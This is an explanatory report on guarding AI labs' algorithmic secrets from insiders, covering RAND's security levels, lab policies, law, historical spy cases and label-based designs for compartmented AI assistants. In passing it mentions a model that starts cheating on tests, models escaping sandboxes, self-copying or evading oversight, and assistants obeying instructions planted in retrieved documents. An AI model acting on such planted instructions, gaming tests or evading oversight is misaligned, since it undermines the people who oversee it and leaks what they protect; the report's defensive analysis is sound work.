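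The method is better suited to listing threats and finding where experts agree. Participants largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2, the danger from insiders, and the need for compartments. They disagreed about costly physical defenses, which former intelligence staff mostly thought essential and some cybersecurity specialists doubted. The results do not measure how much a given defense would reduce theft. RAND describes the levels as benchmarks for calibration and warns against using them as a compliance checklist.

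The workshop's date also matters because the experts voted before internal assistants became the normal way to work at a frontier lab.

### What each level adds against insiders

The levels are cumulative, so a lab at ISL4 also does everything listed for ISL1 to ISL3.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main additions against insiders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Confidentiality agreements that name algorithmic insights |
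| ISL2 | Opportunistic professionals (OC2) | Need-to-know sharing that managers enforce; access by role; security training; exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Formal compartments; background screening; monitoring for unusual behavior; spot checks; limits on screenshots, copying and removable drives |
| ISL4 | Most state operations (OC4) | Two people required to open the most sensitive material; separate encryption keys for each compartment; traceable copies; travel limits; reporting of relationships; searches on leaving |
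| ISL5 | Top-priority state operations (OC5) | Government clearance or an equivalent; one top compartment per person; no remote work; possibly housing on site |

The biggest change for insiders comes at ISL3, where the company's login system enforces each compartment's access list instead of leaving need-to-know to a manager's discretion. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think an ordinary company could reach this level, since defense contractors already work in similar ways. Higher levels also restrict what employees do outside work. At ISL4, an employee may need approval for a trip abroad or have to declare a relationship that could expose her to pressure.

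The measures at ISL4 include mandatory vacations. A colleague who takes over someone's duties for two weeks may notice an arrangement that only the absent employee was maintaining. Banks have long used mandatory vacations against embezzlers. The measure would work less well if the absent employee's AI agents kept running and nobody checked what they were doing.

### The rules for AI tools

Three of RAND's measures deal directly with AI tools, and all three are mainly about keeping secrets from outsiders.

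At ISL1, a lab keeps experimental models and test interfaces off the public internet or puts them behind a strong login. This stops a stranger from finding an unreleased model by scanning for it, but it doesn't keep out employees, who already have a login.

At ISL2, a lab controls which secrets it uses as training data. RAND is especially concerned about models whose answers reach the public, and asks for a risk review before anyone trains on material such as design notes. A model trained on the notes should run only within the same security boundary as the notes. This helps against insiders if the boundary encloses a single project, but RAND doesn't require it to be that narrow, so a lab could draw it around the whole company.

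ISL4 bars developers who work with sensitive insights from using external AI coding assistants that send data to another company. This rule would affect a frontier lab less than a bank or a carmaker, because the lab's staff mostly use its own models, as when an Anthropic engineer asks Claude about a training run. The rule also starts one level above ISL3, the level meant to address insiders. At ISL3, a lab would have to rely on lists of approved websites and on software that detects outgoing data to stop someone from pasting a secret into an outside chatbot.

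Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name leakage through in-house assistants as a threat, but none of their measures is specific to it. They count it among the 38 attack methods carried over from the 2024 report, although that report doesn't list it. RAND classed six other methods as new after experts asked for defenses that had no counterpart in weight security. Leakage through assistants isn't one of the six, which may be why it has no dedicated measure.

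### Applying the general measures to an assistant

Several broader measures could still cover an internal assistant, depending on how a lab interprets them.

At ISL3, systems that hold a compartment's data accept only identities that the login system has authorized for that compartment. An assistant's index holds such data, so the rule applies to it. But a lab could satisfy the wording by authorizing the assistant's own service account for every compartment, which would recreate the confused deputy problem. RAND also calls for membership changes to take effect automatically on all connected systems. If a lab counts caches, summaries and agents' memories as connected systems, this would solve the problem of copies that remain accessible after a user's permission ends.

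ISL3 also calls for monitoring of information that moves between compartments. Repeated copying from several compartments into one place must set off an alert. This comes closer than any other ISL3 measure to catching aggregation, but a company-wide index copies from every compartment into one place each time it updates. To avoid constant alerts, the lab would have to exempt the indexing program and monitor the AI tool's answers instead. Suppose 3,000 employees each ask 20 questions a day and 1% of the answers draw on more than one compartment. That would produce 600 alerts a day, which at five minutes each would take 50 hours to review, or more than six people's full working day. The monitoring would also miss a recipe that someone assembled from files in a single compartment or from files outside any compartment.

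A less familiar ISL3 measure fits assistants well. RAND suggests that software assemble the parts of a sensitive method only while a particular job needs them, then remove the assembled copy, to shorten the time in which a complete secret exists anywhere. A permanent index of the whole company works against this by keeping the parts ready for assembly at all times. A lab that followed RAND's suggestion would give the assistant the material for one task and take it away afterwards.

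At ISL4, the operating system marks sensitive files and passes the marks on to anything made from them, so copies and exports stay under the same restrictions. This is difficult to do with a shared AI assistant. If its answers inherit the marks of every file it has read, every answer will soon carry every restriction, but if they don't, a summary of a sensitive file will be unrestricted. Running separate copies of the assistant would avoid the problem but cost more.

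ISL4 also uses traceable copies. A lab can give each user a slightly different version of a document so that it can trace a leak to its source. Changes in wording work poorly because an assistant will rephrase them. A changed number in a training recipe is more likely to survive, but an assistant that reads two people's versions may point out that the numbers differ.

The ISL4 measure with the most direct effect is to reduce or eliminate databases and services that highly sensitive compartments share. On a plain reading, this rules out a single index or agent memory that covers all of those compartments, however carefully the software checks permissions. ISL4 also requires independent testing of each compartment for hidden ways in, and a tester could ask the assistant about a project the tester isn't authorized to see.

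A lab can therefore meet ISL3, the benchmark meant for insider threats, while giving a single assistant access to all its secrets. RAND lets labs adopt measures in any order, so a lab whose staff depend heavily on assistants has good reason to separate the indexes of its most sensitive projects long before it builds shielded rooms or restricts anyone's travel.

### What the labs have promised

The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* judges frontier labs' security to be broadly at RAND's level 3, enough to protect against criminals and insiders but not states. It doesn't score any lab against the full benchmark, and the lapses it cites cast doubt on even that rating. In April 2026, an unauthorized group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. The essay also credits Anthropic with some controls closer to level 4, such as limits on how fast data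 can leave its network, which slow the theft of model weights but not of a short algorithmic recipe.

Labs set out their own commitments in safety frameworks, which link precautions to how dangerous a model is. Anthropic (2026) calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* a "voluntary framework". Earlier versions grouped the required safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research center GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

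In October 2024, Anthropic described its plans for the third level, ASL-3. The plans, included in the company's version history (Anthropic, 2026), go well beyond protecting model weights. Several clearance levels would control employees' access to sensitive material, "including training techniques and hyperparameters" (the settings of a training run). Research tools would give each user only essential access. These measures would cover much of what an internal assistant could expose, but Anthropic described them as non-binding.

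On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 had to protect against. The standard had always excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but a revised footnote now excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders as separate groups. This put a skilled employee with no foreign backer out of scope, along with an unskilled one recruited by a state. Eight days later, the company applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

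The change is arguably candid, since few companies could stop a skilled engineer with broad access. But sophistication has since become a worse way to distinguish between insiders. An employee who could never have found and understood six other teams' work alone may now be able to with an AI assistant, and it is hard to say whether that makes the employee sophisticated.

It is also unclear how much force the exclusion still has. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required ASL-3 safeguards for deploying a model that had passed certain thresholds, so a gap in the standard mattered more then. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around published safety goals and risk reports. None of the changes it announced from then through May brings the excluded insiders back into scope. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8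 and deals with the ASLs in an appendix of notes.

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it complies with the law, and described its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework has an entry on insider threats. OpenAI screens and trains employees and contractors, monitors for unusual activity, and runs models in sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists model weights, training data and customer data among the company's critical assets. It doesn't list algorithmic secrets, though the wording leaves room for other assets.

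These commitments are too general to give much guidance on a particular tool. "Monitoring for anomalous activity" might include the questions employees ask an assistant, or only their logins and downloads. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post criticizing the framework's 2025 revision, similarly calls it "impossible to evaluate security level based on principles like these".

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, whatever the plans for deployment. That threshold is based on the model's capabilities, but even an ordinary model can expose a training recipe if it has access to the right files.

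The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security in line with RAND's level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it. Level 2 doesn't cover insiders, so the recommendation for weapons and cyberattacks doesn't require defenses against the company's own staff. All of these recommendations concern the theft of model weights.

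### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to provide adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the infrastructure they run on. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. Under the code, companies should name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. They should also run background checks on people who could gain access to unreleased weights, and use sandboxes that prevent a model from copying itself out. OpenAI's framework follows the code's headings closely.

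California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company, and how it manages catastrophic risks from its own internal use of models. The law doesn't set a security level, so a company can comply with a framework that commits it to very little, but it risks a fine if it breaks its published commitments. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was amended to largely follow the California law.

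| Document | Insiders | Algorithmic secrets | Internal AI tools | Binding? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | ASL-3 excluded sophisticated and state-compromised insiders | Only in non-binding plans from 2024 | Limits on research tools, in the same plans | No |
| OpenAI's governance framework | Screening, training and monitoring | Not named | Some risks of models evading oversight | Yes, in California |
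| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | From RAND's level 3 upward | No, weights only | Risks from models that speed up AI research | No |
| EU code of practice | Yes | No, weights only | Sandboxes against self-copying | Voluntary, but the AI Act behind it binds |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No, weights only | Catastrophic risks from internal use | Yes |

Where these documents deal with internal AI, they mostly treat the model as the danger, since it might escape its sandbox, evade oversight or be stolen. None of the binding rules in the table mentions an employee who uses an obedient assistant to collect trade secrets.

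Legislators concentrated on weights because they wanted to prevent mass deaths and enormous damage, and stolen weights give a malicious group a dangerous model at once. OpenAI uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A stolen training method does no such harm until someone builds a model with it, and in the meantime it looks like an ordinary commercial loss, which trade secret law already covers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues respond that some insights could lower the barriers to dangerous capabilities, particularly inexpensive techniques that make public models stronger.

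California's law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and efficient training methods can keep a model below that threshold. Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer operations. If Anthropic counts operations the way the law specifies, its efficient methods put those models outside the requirement to protect unreleased weights, and the law doesn't protect the methods either.

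## Compartmentalization in government and in AI labs

The main defense RAND proposes for algorithmic secrets is to divide them into compartments. The US government has compartmentalized its own secrets since the Second World War, and official inquiries have described where this failed in far more detail than any AI lab has described its own failures.

### Levels, lists and the need to know

The American classification system is based on a 2009 executive order that sorts secrets by the harm a leak could do. Confidential information could cause "damage" to national security, Secret information "serious damage", and Top Secret information "exceptionally grave damage". People who need access fill in a long questionnaire about their past, investigators check the answers, and an agency decides how far to trust each applicant. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence counted about 4 million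 people with clearances in October 2017.

To read a particular classified document, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know. In practice, need-to-know is a weaker test than the clearance. A guard or a login system can check a clearance in seconds, but whoever holds the document has to judge the need, often from little more than the request.

A compartment restricts certain information to a list of people approved in advance. Intelligence agencies use compartments for their sources and methods, and the military uses "special access programs" for projects such as unannounced weapons. To add someone, a manager nominates them, a security officer confirms their clearance and explains what the compartment protects, and the new member signs a further agreement. Officials call this "reading someone in." When the member moves to other work, officials "read them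 out" by ending their access and reminding them that the duty of secrecy continues. Much of the work happens in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room built to prevent eavesdropping, and staff leave their phones outside.

People still remember what they learned after being read out of a program, so the government also relies on the threat of prison. A lab has weaker deterrents. It can sue a former employee or ask prosecutors to act, but either route usually requires proof that the information was a trade secret.

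### Klaus Fuchs and the trusted insider

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who fled the Nazis, became a British subject in 1942 and worked on Britain's secret atomic bomb project. Britain's Security Service had reports of his politics but let him continue. He began passing secrets to Soviet intelligence in 1941. When he joined the American project at the end of 1943, US officials accepted Britain's assurance about him instead of investigating him themselves. At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, he worked on implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core. In June 1945, weeks before the first test, he gave his courier a description of the weapon.

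General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, called compartmentalization "the very heart of security" and wanted scientists to know only what their own jobs required. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, persuaded him to allow freer discussion there, including a regular colloquium for the scientific staff, because he thought they would solve problems faster. The laboratory was closed to outsiders but fairly open to its own staff, and Fuchs was an authorized member of that staff.

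In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated, long before Soviet archives opened, that Fuchs and three other spies had together advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months. Stricter compartmentalization would have reduced what Fuchs learned about other groups' work. But he would still have known about implosion, one of the project's most valuable secrets, because it was his job.

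Compartments can reduce the number of people with access to a secret, but they can't stop a member of the team responsible for the secret from leaking it. Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, while perhaps only dozens at any one lab needed the key details of a given breakthrough.

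Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of passing the secret on. With 2,000 such people, the chance that at least one does so is about 86% a year, and with 40 it is about 4%. But a spy agency would concentrate on the 40. If that made each of them ten times as likely to pass the secret on, the figure would rise to 33%, still well below 86%.

### Jack Teixeira and the people who run the network

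Jack Teixeira maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit of the Air National Guard in Massachusetts. He held a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence because someone who repairs a classified network may see what is on it. His job did not require him to study the intelligence reports stored there. Starting in 2022, he posted reports in chat groups on Discord, many of them about the war in Ukraine. He copied out the text at first and later photographed the reports. A judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison in November 2024.

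The Air Force's inspector general reported in December 2023 that the unit had encouraged its technical staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why the network mattered. The inspector general called this improper, partly because it made colleagues less sure when to question someone's need-to-know. A few members of the unit knew of as many as four suspicious incidents, including one in which Teixeira took notes on classified material. According to the inspector general, a full report from any of these members would probably have shortened the leak by several months.

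Edward Snowden, a contractor with technical duties at the National Security Agency (NSA), took far more. In 2013 he gave journalists documents about the agency's surveillance programs. The House Intelligence Committee's 2016 review said he took about 1.5 million documents and described his use of automated tools to download them in bulk.

A compartment's member list usually consists of the people who need its contents for their work. Administrators, backup systems and search tools may be able to read the same files without being on the list. In a lab, the account an AI assistant uses to index files may be able to read every compartment.

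### The facts nobody joined

The 9/11 Commission found the opposite failure in the handling of Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, two of the September 11, 2001 hijackers, who were on the plane that hit the Pentagon. The CIA learned in January 2000 that Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, had a US visa, and in March that Hazmi, his associate, had flown to Los Angeles. It did not get the two men onto the government's watchlist until August 2001. When the FBI then began looking for Mihdhar, a criminal investigator in New York asked to join the search. An FBI analyst told him he couldn't because of "the wall", a set of rules separating intelligence work from criminal cases. The commission concluded that she had misunderstood the rules.

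In its 2004 report, the commission objected that need-to-know assumes officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. It also noted that employees risked punishment for sharing too much but not for sharing too little. Employees unsure of a rule will therefore tend to read it strictly, as the analyst did.

Agencies shared information more widely after the attacks, which gave individual insiders access to more of it. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied more than 250,000 diplomatic cables from a network that served both the military and the State Department. The State Department then cut that network off from its database of cables.

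A lab could easily repeat the earlier mistake. If one team notices that a new model has started to cheat on tests, and another knows what changed in training that week, strict compartments could keep them from finding the cause, because neither team would know to ask the other.

### What is known about the labs

Labs have reasons not to describe their security. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that companies could compete publicly on safety research but less easily on cybersecurity, because much of that work has to happen quietly. He also said that, before Anthropic existed, he had shown an early document about scaling up AI to only a few people and other documents to "almost no one". He was partly inspired by the physicist Leo Szilard, who had urged colleagues to keep nuclear research secret.

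OpenAI's compartments are the best known, mostly through anonymous sources. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarized a Financial Times report that relied on unnamed people close to the company. They described "tenting", under which only employees cleared for a project could see its code and data or join conversations about it. OpenAI had used tenting for o1, the reasoning model it developed in 2024. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, which also drew on the Financial Times, added that only employees cleared for o1 could discuss it in shared office space.

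SiliconANGLE reported that the changes sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. According to Design & Reuse, OpenAI said no single incident had prompted them. OpenAI also used fingerprint scans to control access to sensitive areas and kept some systems offline unless someone approved an internet connection.

The tents were hard to work with at first. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, adding that OpenAI later gave more people access to the things they needed without giving them access to others. The original design was also a security problem, because if people have to join a whole project to get one fact, managers will admit them, and membership will grow until the restriction protects very little.

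Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in mid-2025, gave a rare account of the company under his own name. He called OpenAI a very secretive place, with several Slack workspaces that had different permissions, and described one giant code repository. The single repository fits what former employees later told Reuters about the breadth of access to code.

By November 2026, OpenAI had also put up physical barriers. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) described another Financial Times investigation, which cited a person familiar with each company's plans. The investigation reported "tented spaces" and turnstiles in OpenAI's offices, with private and public meeting rooms in separate areas. At Meta, other staff cannot enter the building that houses the Superintelligence Lab, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. On the record,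 OpenAI said only that it takes protecting its technology, data and people seriously "as a matter of national importance".

Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. It did not say how it divides research internally, and its 2024 plan for several clearance levels was non-binding. The company was more specific in a stock-market filing that Constantin quotes, where it said that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more to try. It also warned that states and competitors could pressure staff after they joined. The filing is stronger evidence than a comment to a newspaper because a company can face legal liability for false statements in it.

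Little is publicly known about compartments inside Google DeepMind. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing current and former researchers, that the company had begun delaying publication of some strategically important papers for six months. The delay keeps ideas from outsiders but doesn't limit what other employees can see.

### Hiring from the intelligence services

Compartmentalization requires people to decide who gets access and to notice when someone tries to get around the restrictions. Labs have been hiring people for this work. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce data company Revelio Labs.

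| Company | Counterintelligence hires, 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to mid-November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | not given | not given | 16 |

Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. The companies grew over the same period, which may explain some of the increase. The counts also depend on how Revelio sorts job titles, and they don't separate people hired to protect research from those hired to protect executives or offices.

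OpenAI's advertised requirements have also risen, according to 虎嗅网's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese article about the hiring. In early 2024 the company wanted an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience. It now wants a senior investigator with at least eight years' and a US government security clearance. Only the government can grant a clearance, so the requirement largely limits the job to people who have worked for the government or its contractors.

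The senior appointments are on record. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. In August 2025, OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA. The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited intelligence staff for "internal risk" roles watching its own employees.

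These specialists may find it hardest to restrain the people at the top, who usually have access to every compartment. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that by the time security staff raise concerns about someone close to an executive, the executive may be too emotionally invested to listen. Meta's rule for senior vice-presidents is a step toward treating rank and need-to-know separately, as the government does, at least in its written rules.

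### Dr. Chen's question

In a RAND example, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues follow a request from a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, through each insight security level (ISL). She needs to know how a secret training recipe responds to different mixtures of data. The recipe belongs to the company's training team and saves hundreds of millions of dollars in computing costs.

| Level | How Dr. Chen gets her answer | What a thief with her account gets |
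| --- | --- | --- |
| No compartments | A colleague pastes the full recipe into a shared channel, and she downloads it | The full recipe, with no record of who read it |
| ISL1 | She opens the training team's repository and reads the full recipe | The full recipe and other teams' secrets, though the company has some logs |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the training team's lead, who sends a summary | Her own team's files and the summary |
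| ISL3 | The compartment's owner approves, and a member writes a sanitized summary | Much the same; requests to several compartments set off an alert |
| ISL4 | Two members approve, and her copy carries a unique marker | Much the same; a leaked copy points back to her |
| ISL5 | Two members write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it over by hand | Much the same, but only from inside a secure site with no outside network |

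The largest gain comes at ISL2, before the company buys any special technology. Someone on the training team works out what Dr. Chen needs and writes a summary containing only that, so her account no longer holds the recipe. She receives roughly the same summary at every higher level.

However, ISL2 depends on people, and a busy team lead might send the whole document because that is quicker than writing a summary. At ISL3, the company gives each compartment a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents, such as "ALPINE" for the training recipe and "SUMMIT" for the data work. The login system keeps Dr. Chen out of ALPINE regardless of what anyone intends, and the first transfer from ALPINE to SUMMIT triggers an alert.

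ISL4 protects against a thief who has taken over SUMMIT's servers as well as her account. ALPINE's files use different encryption keys, so controlling every SUMMIT machine would not let him read them. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works in ALPINE. She sends her request through administrators who may see where it is going but not its technical content.

RAND's scenario doesn't cover a thief who uses the account of someone on the training team. At ISL2 and ISL3, he would get the recipe. At ISL4, he would need a second authorized person to open the most sensitive material, and at ISL5 he would also have to get into the building. Even then, he could take whatever the account's owner already had open or, if he were the employee himself, what he remembered. Fuchs would have been such an employee, with authorized access as a member of ALPINE.

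An honest summary of how efficiency changes with the data might also reveal very little by itself, but if Dr. Chen's team asks twenty follow-up questions over a year, the answers together may allow someone to work out part of the recipe. The alert for a first transfer won't help with the twentieth, because transfers between the two compartments will look routine by then. Someone in ALPINE would have to review the earlier answers before approving each new one.

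RAND doesn't estimate the delays. If each answer took two working days and Dr. Chen needed four rounds to settle one decision about data, she would wait eight working days for something a colleague could have explained in one conversation. Or she might never ask, because she can't see enough of ALPINE's work to know that it is relevant to hers.

### What secrecy costs research

No public study has measured how compartments affect the speed of research at an AI lab. People told the Financial Times that OpenAI's tents had made work between teams harder, but they gave no figures. Evidence from other fields is suggestive, but none of it is a close match.

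At Los Alamos, Richard Feynman supervised a group of Army recruits who ran calculations on punch-card machines without being told what the calculations were for. Feynman got Oppenheimer's permission to tell them, and he recalled that they then began to improve the methods themselves and work through the night. They had finished three problems in the previous nine months, and they finished nine in the next three, nine times the earlier rate. These figures are one man's recollection, decades later. The group also changed how it scheduled the work and had more practice by then, so learning the purpose can't account for the whole increase.

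Secrecy also created a physical danger. Staff at the plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which enriched uranium for the bomb, stored the uranium in ways that could have started an accidental chain reaction. They didn't know enough about the physics to see the risk. The physicist Emilio Segrè noticed the problem on a visit, and Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain it.

In a better-controlled study, published in 2013, the economist Heidi Williams examined human genes that the company Celera had sequenced before the public genome project did. Celera restricted others' use of that data by contract for up to two years. Williams found 20% to 30% less later research and product development on those genes than on others, and the gap persisted after the data became public. In a later study of gene patents, which limit use but disclose the sequence, Bhaven Sampat and Williams found no comparable effect,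 so restricted access may do more harm than ownership. But Celera's restrictions applied to outsiders, whereas Dr. Chen shares an employer with the people who hold the information and can at least ask them for it.

Separation sometimes helps research. In an experiment using a programming contest, the business scholars Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani let some participants see one another's unfinished solutions. Those participants efficiently improved existing approaches but explored fewer new ones. A lab might therefore want two teams to work on a problem separately for a while, but it could still let them share their results afterwards.

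Secrecy also limits who can check a lab's work. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. At ISL5, RAND would restrict the most sensitive insights to people within one country's clearance system and rule out routine sharing with foreign staff. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that 38% of the top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. Where people studied doesn't establish their citizenship, but a citizens-only rule would clearly exclude a large part of the field.

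Aschenbrenner argued that security was worth the slowdown. He wrote that a 10% slowdown might hurt one lab against its competitors, but that the United States would be better off if every lab accepted it, because keeping 90% of its speed is better than having everything stolen. The 10% was hypothetical, and the comparison assumes that security works completely and that the country would lose everything without it. He also pointed to trading firms, which keep secrets that an employee could supposedly explain to a rival in an hour. But many of those firms pay departing staff to stay out of the industry for months, and California, where most of the leading American labs are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements not to work for a competitor.

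His 10% figure still helps estimate how much protection would justify the slowdown. A lab that works 10% more slowly loses about 1.2 months of progress a year. If a complete theft would wipe out a nine-month lead, compartmentalization breaks even when it reduces the yearly chance of such a theft by about 13 percentage points (1.2 divided by 9). If it slows only a fifth of the lab's research, the threshold falls to about 2.7 points. Compartmentalizing a few valuable methods is therefore much easier to justify than compartmentalizing everything.

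The experts RAND consulted disagreed over whether the benefits of strong security justified the damage to productivity, collaboration and company culture in particular organizations. Those who wanted strong security generally accepted that it would do such damage, and those who stressed the damage generally accepted that the threat was real. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that judgment to each lab, because it depends on how much the lab's secrets are worth. A lab could narrow the disagreement by timing how long requests like Dr. Chen's take before and after it restricts access, and counting how many people stop making them.

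## How a compartmented assistant would work

A lab that divides its research into compartments has to divide its assistant in the same way, or staff will get from the assistant what the access lists deny them. Permission mirroring helps by letting an assistant fetch only what its user could open. But it doesn't control whether the assistant then copies what it has read into a shared memory, a message or a file. Computer scientists working on military systems studied that problem in the 1970s, and several recent designs for AI agents use their solution.

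### Labels that add up

Landwehr (1981), in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*, describes the basic scheme. Each document has a label made of a sensitivity level and a set of compartments, which may be empty. Each person has a clearance of the same form. A person with level *a* and compartments *C* may read a document with level *b* and compartments *D* only if

a ≥ b and C ⊇ D

The reader's level must be at least as high as the document's, and the reader must belong to every compartment on the document's label.

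The rule for combining documents comes from Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Anything made from two sources takes the higher of their levels and all the compartments of both. Labels ordered this way form a lattice, so any two have a single lowest label at or above both. Software can therefore compute one label for an answer, however many documents the assistant used.

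Suppose a lab has three levels (Internal, Restricted and Critical) and the two compartments from RAND's example (ALPINE for the training recipe and SUMMIT for the data work).

| Material | Level | Compartments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding style guide | Internal | None |
| Test results for mixtures of training text | Restricted | SUMMIT |
| Training recipe | Critical | ALPINE |
| Answer that draws on all three | Critical | ALPINE and SUMMIT |

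An engineer who belongs only to ALPINE can read the recipe but not the answer, because the answer contains SUMMIT material. A manager who belongs to both compartments but has only Restricted clearance can't read the answer either. If ALPINE has 12 members, SUMMIT has 30, and four people belong to both, at most four people can see the answer.

The scheme also limits writing. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) developed a mathematical model of security for the military, and Landwehr sums up the best-known version in two rules: "no read up" and "no write down." The second rule prevents a program that has read a secret file from copying the contents into a less secret one. Sandhu's 1993 tutorial, *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, explains that this rule applies to programs and not to people. The military trusts a cleared officer to leave secrets out of an unclassified memo,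 but a program may contain code its user doesn't know about. The rule should also apply to an AI assistant, because it may follow instructions hidden in a document it reads.

People can also work below their own clearance. In Sandhu's example, a user with Top Secret clearance logs in at the Secret level, so his programs can neither read nor leak Top Secret files. A lab employee who belongs to both compartments could likewise open a session limited to SUMMIT. The assistant wouldn't fetch anything from ALPINE, so it could write notes that everyone in SUMMIT may read.

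*enclawed* (2026) applies the Bell-LaPadula model to a gateway for AI assistants. It uses attribute-based rules only within compartments, because its designers found such rules harder to verify formally and more likely to drift from the intended policy.

### Filtering before the model reads

A compartmented assistant should remove forbidden passages before the model sees them, and it can do so at two points. The simpler design searches one company-wide index and then discards the passages the user may not read, which can leave very few. If a search returns the 50 closest passages and the user may read 4% of the index, only two will remain on average, and more useful permitted passages may have ranked just below the cutoff.

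The other design searches only material the user may read. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) compares a single shared index with a dedicated index for each possible combination of a user's roles. The shared index uses the least storage, while dedicated indexes make searches most efficient. But eight compartments have 256 possible combinations, so dedicated indexes would need 256 copies of any passage open to everyone.

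Labs would probably need far fewer labels than their scheme allows. Sandhu describes a lattice based on common military practice, in which four levels and eight categories allowed 1,024 labels but only 21 were in use. A lab could also keep one index per label, search every index that the session's label covers, and merge the results. That avoids duplicate copies but requires several searches for each question.

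Each index needs the same label as the documents in it, because anyone who can read the index can in effect read the documents. An index stores passages as vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that most of a passage can be reconstructed from its vector. It also notes that early releases of several vector databases had no login check.

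The filter should be ordinary software that compares labels. *ARBITER* (2025) tested a language model for deciding which requests a role permits, and the model was right 85% of the time on a synthetic test. The paper describes this accuracy as too low for a company to deploy.

Checking permissions only at the start of a request is also not enough. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a document anyone may read can contain planted instructions, and recommends checking permissions again before any retrieved text reaches the model. For assistants that follow links from one record to the next, *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that checks authorization at every step.

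### Memory, tools and accounts

The label rules apply to everything else the assistant reads or writes.

A conversation takes on the label of each document the assistant reads into it. If the assistant opens the ALPINE recipe to answer the third question, ALPINE stays on the label for the fourth, even if that question is unrelated, because the recipe is still in the text the model works from. Saved memories, summaries and cached answers keep the label of the conversation that produced them. Before reusing one in a new session, the software compares its label with the session's.

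Before each tool call, the software compares the conversation's label with the destination. The assistant may send ALPINE material to a channel only if everyone in the channel is allowed to read it. Web searches count as sending, because the search terms reach an outside server.

An agent should use its user's credentials, limited further by the session's label. DORA, a Google research program on software teams, advises companies never to connect AI tools to internal data through a "super user mode" or a shared service account. It also found that AI tools improve individual effectiveness and code quality more when they have access to internal data, so any compartment that cuts off useful material will reduce those gains.

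Labels are poor at catching what Denning called implicit flows, in which a program's choices reveal a secret that it never copies. Suppose an agent files a maintenance ticket whenever ALPINE's training run crashes. Even if the ticket is blank, anyone who can see the queue learns of the crash, and on a day with no ticket they learn that the run hasn't crashed. To prevent this, the lab would have to give the ticket ALPINE's label, which would hide it from the maintenance staff who need it.

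### Models trained on restricted data

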